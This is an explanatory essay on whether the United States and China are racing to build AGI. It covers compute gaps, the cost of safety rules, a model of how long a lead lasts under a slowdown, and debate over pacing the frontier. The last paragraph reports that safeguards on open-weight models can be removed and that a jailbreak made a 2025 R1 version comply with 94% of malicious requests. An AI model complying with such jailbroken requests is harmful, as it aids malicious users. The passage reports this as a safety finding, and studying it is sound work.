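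Wu's statement is good evidence about Alibaba, and DeepSeek's founder says much the same about his own company. Such statements are weaker evidence about the government, which controls far more money. ChinaTalk's *Is China racing to develop AGI?* sensibly considers policymakers, labs and investors separately. Several Chinese labs share OpenAI's goal, but the government mostly seems to want productive industries that don't depend on American technology. It is still competing for that, and its language is warlike. Chorzempa notes that China's plan refers to storming "heavily fortified positions", while the American plan seeks "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance.

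### Whether China could overtake

A short lag doesn't show that Chinese labs can overtake American ones. Copying helps them less as the gap closes, and China has about a tenth of America's compute. The AI Futures Project expects the decisive years to be 2027 and 2028, when SMIC will still be catching up. In a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander predicts that China won't be able to compete seriously on compute until about 2035, but will then probably pull far ahead because of its factories and power stations.

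American policy could bring that date forward. Alexander cites an estimate that selling China advanced Nvidia chips without restrictions would cut the American advantage in new compute to about twofold.

Alexander describes how China might also win by accepting slightly worse models and putting them into robots, drones and factories sooner. This could be worth more than a lead of a few months if AI improves gradually, but the better model matters more if AI soon starts improving itself very quickly. Anthropic also takes adoption seriously, and dislikes the word "race" because it implies a finish line after which one side has won permanently.

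### Whether the United States would lose by slowing down

Alexander accepts the idea of a race for the sake of argument and asks how much safety rules would cost. The California and New York laws he considers mostly require the largest companies to publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and test for catastrophic risks. He guesses that the tests would cost a company $25 million, or 0.1% of a $25 billion training run. People at AI labs told him that delays and complexity would raise the total to about 1%. A second round of rules might add another 1%, and the combined 2% would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold.

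That loss is tiny when expressed as time. If the leaders' effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a 2% increase in costs sets them back by

ln(1.02) / ln(12) ≈ 0.008 years

or three days. Alexander also considers the possibility that he is wrong by a factor of ten and that ten such burdens pile up. Costs would then rise 2.6-fold, and the delay would be about four and a half months, most of the usual Chinese lag. So his argument covers the rules that legislators were discussing in 2025, but not every rule they might pass.

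Since September 2026 the debate has been about a much bigger step, slowing AI development itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026).

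Suppose the United States is L months ahead and slows to a fraction s of its normal speed, while China carries on at a fraction c of that speed. China catches up after

L / (c − s) months

If American labs had a seven-month lead and Chinese labs kept working at full speed (c = 1), the lead would disappear in seven months if the American labs paused completely, and in 14 if they worked at half speed. But Chinese labs copy American ones, so they would probably slow down too. If they slowed to three quarters of their usual speed, American labs working at half speed would keep their lead for 28 months instead of 14.

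Parrack thinks the United States can slow down and stay ahead because its real advantage is compute, which it would keep. If China put half its compute into research, one American lab could match that and still leave the country with 17 times as much as China for everything else ((9 − 0.5) / 0.5, counting China's compute as 1 and America's as 9). Slowing down might even cause little delay, since accidents and forced pauses had already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. The argument's weak point is that American compute belongs to competing companies, while Beijing might be able to make its companies pool theirs.

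In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) objects that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead. He wants the United States to pause, try hard for an agreement with China, and resume only if the talks fail. The two governments agreed on 26 September to set up a formal AI dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). But the Chinese experts whom Qi quotes in the state-run Global Times see American calls to slow down as another way to contain China, which makes negotiations harder.

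### The hawks' case, and what a lead is for

In May 2026, Anthropic argued that the United States should stay ahead of China in AI. It says the Chinese government already uses AI for censorship, surveillance and hacking, and would use a stronger model for the same purposes within weeks. It also expects a lead to grow, because better models will help build their successors. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the loopholes in its chip controls and stopping distillation. It says a close contest would be worse for safety, because companies on both sides would rush their releases.

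That last point partly answers Gwern. By the formula above, a 24-month lead would let the United States work at half speed for four years before China caught up, even if China didn't slow down. Export controls and a slower pace are therefore compatible, and Amodei supports both. But a long lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to slow down. If American companies use it to race one another, Gwern's question remains unanswered. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the underlying assumption that whoever reaches AGI first wins.

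A more modest use of a lead, even one of a few months, is to give defenders time to prepare for dangerous abilities. Chinese labs publish the weights of most of their best models, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. These are often weak anyway. Under a common jailbreaking technique, a 2025 version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. American safety rules can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability by about the length of the lag. Firefox's developers prepared this way, using early access to Claude Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.
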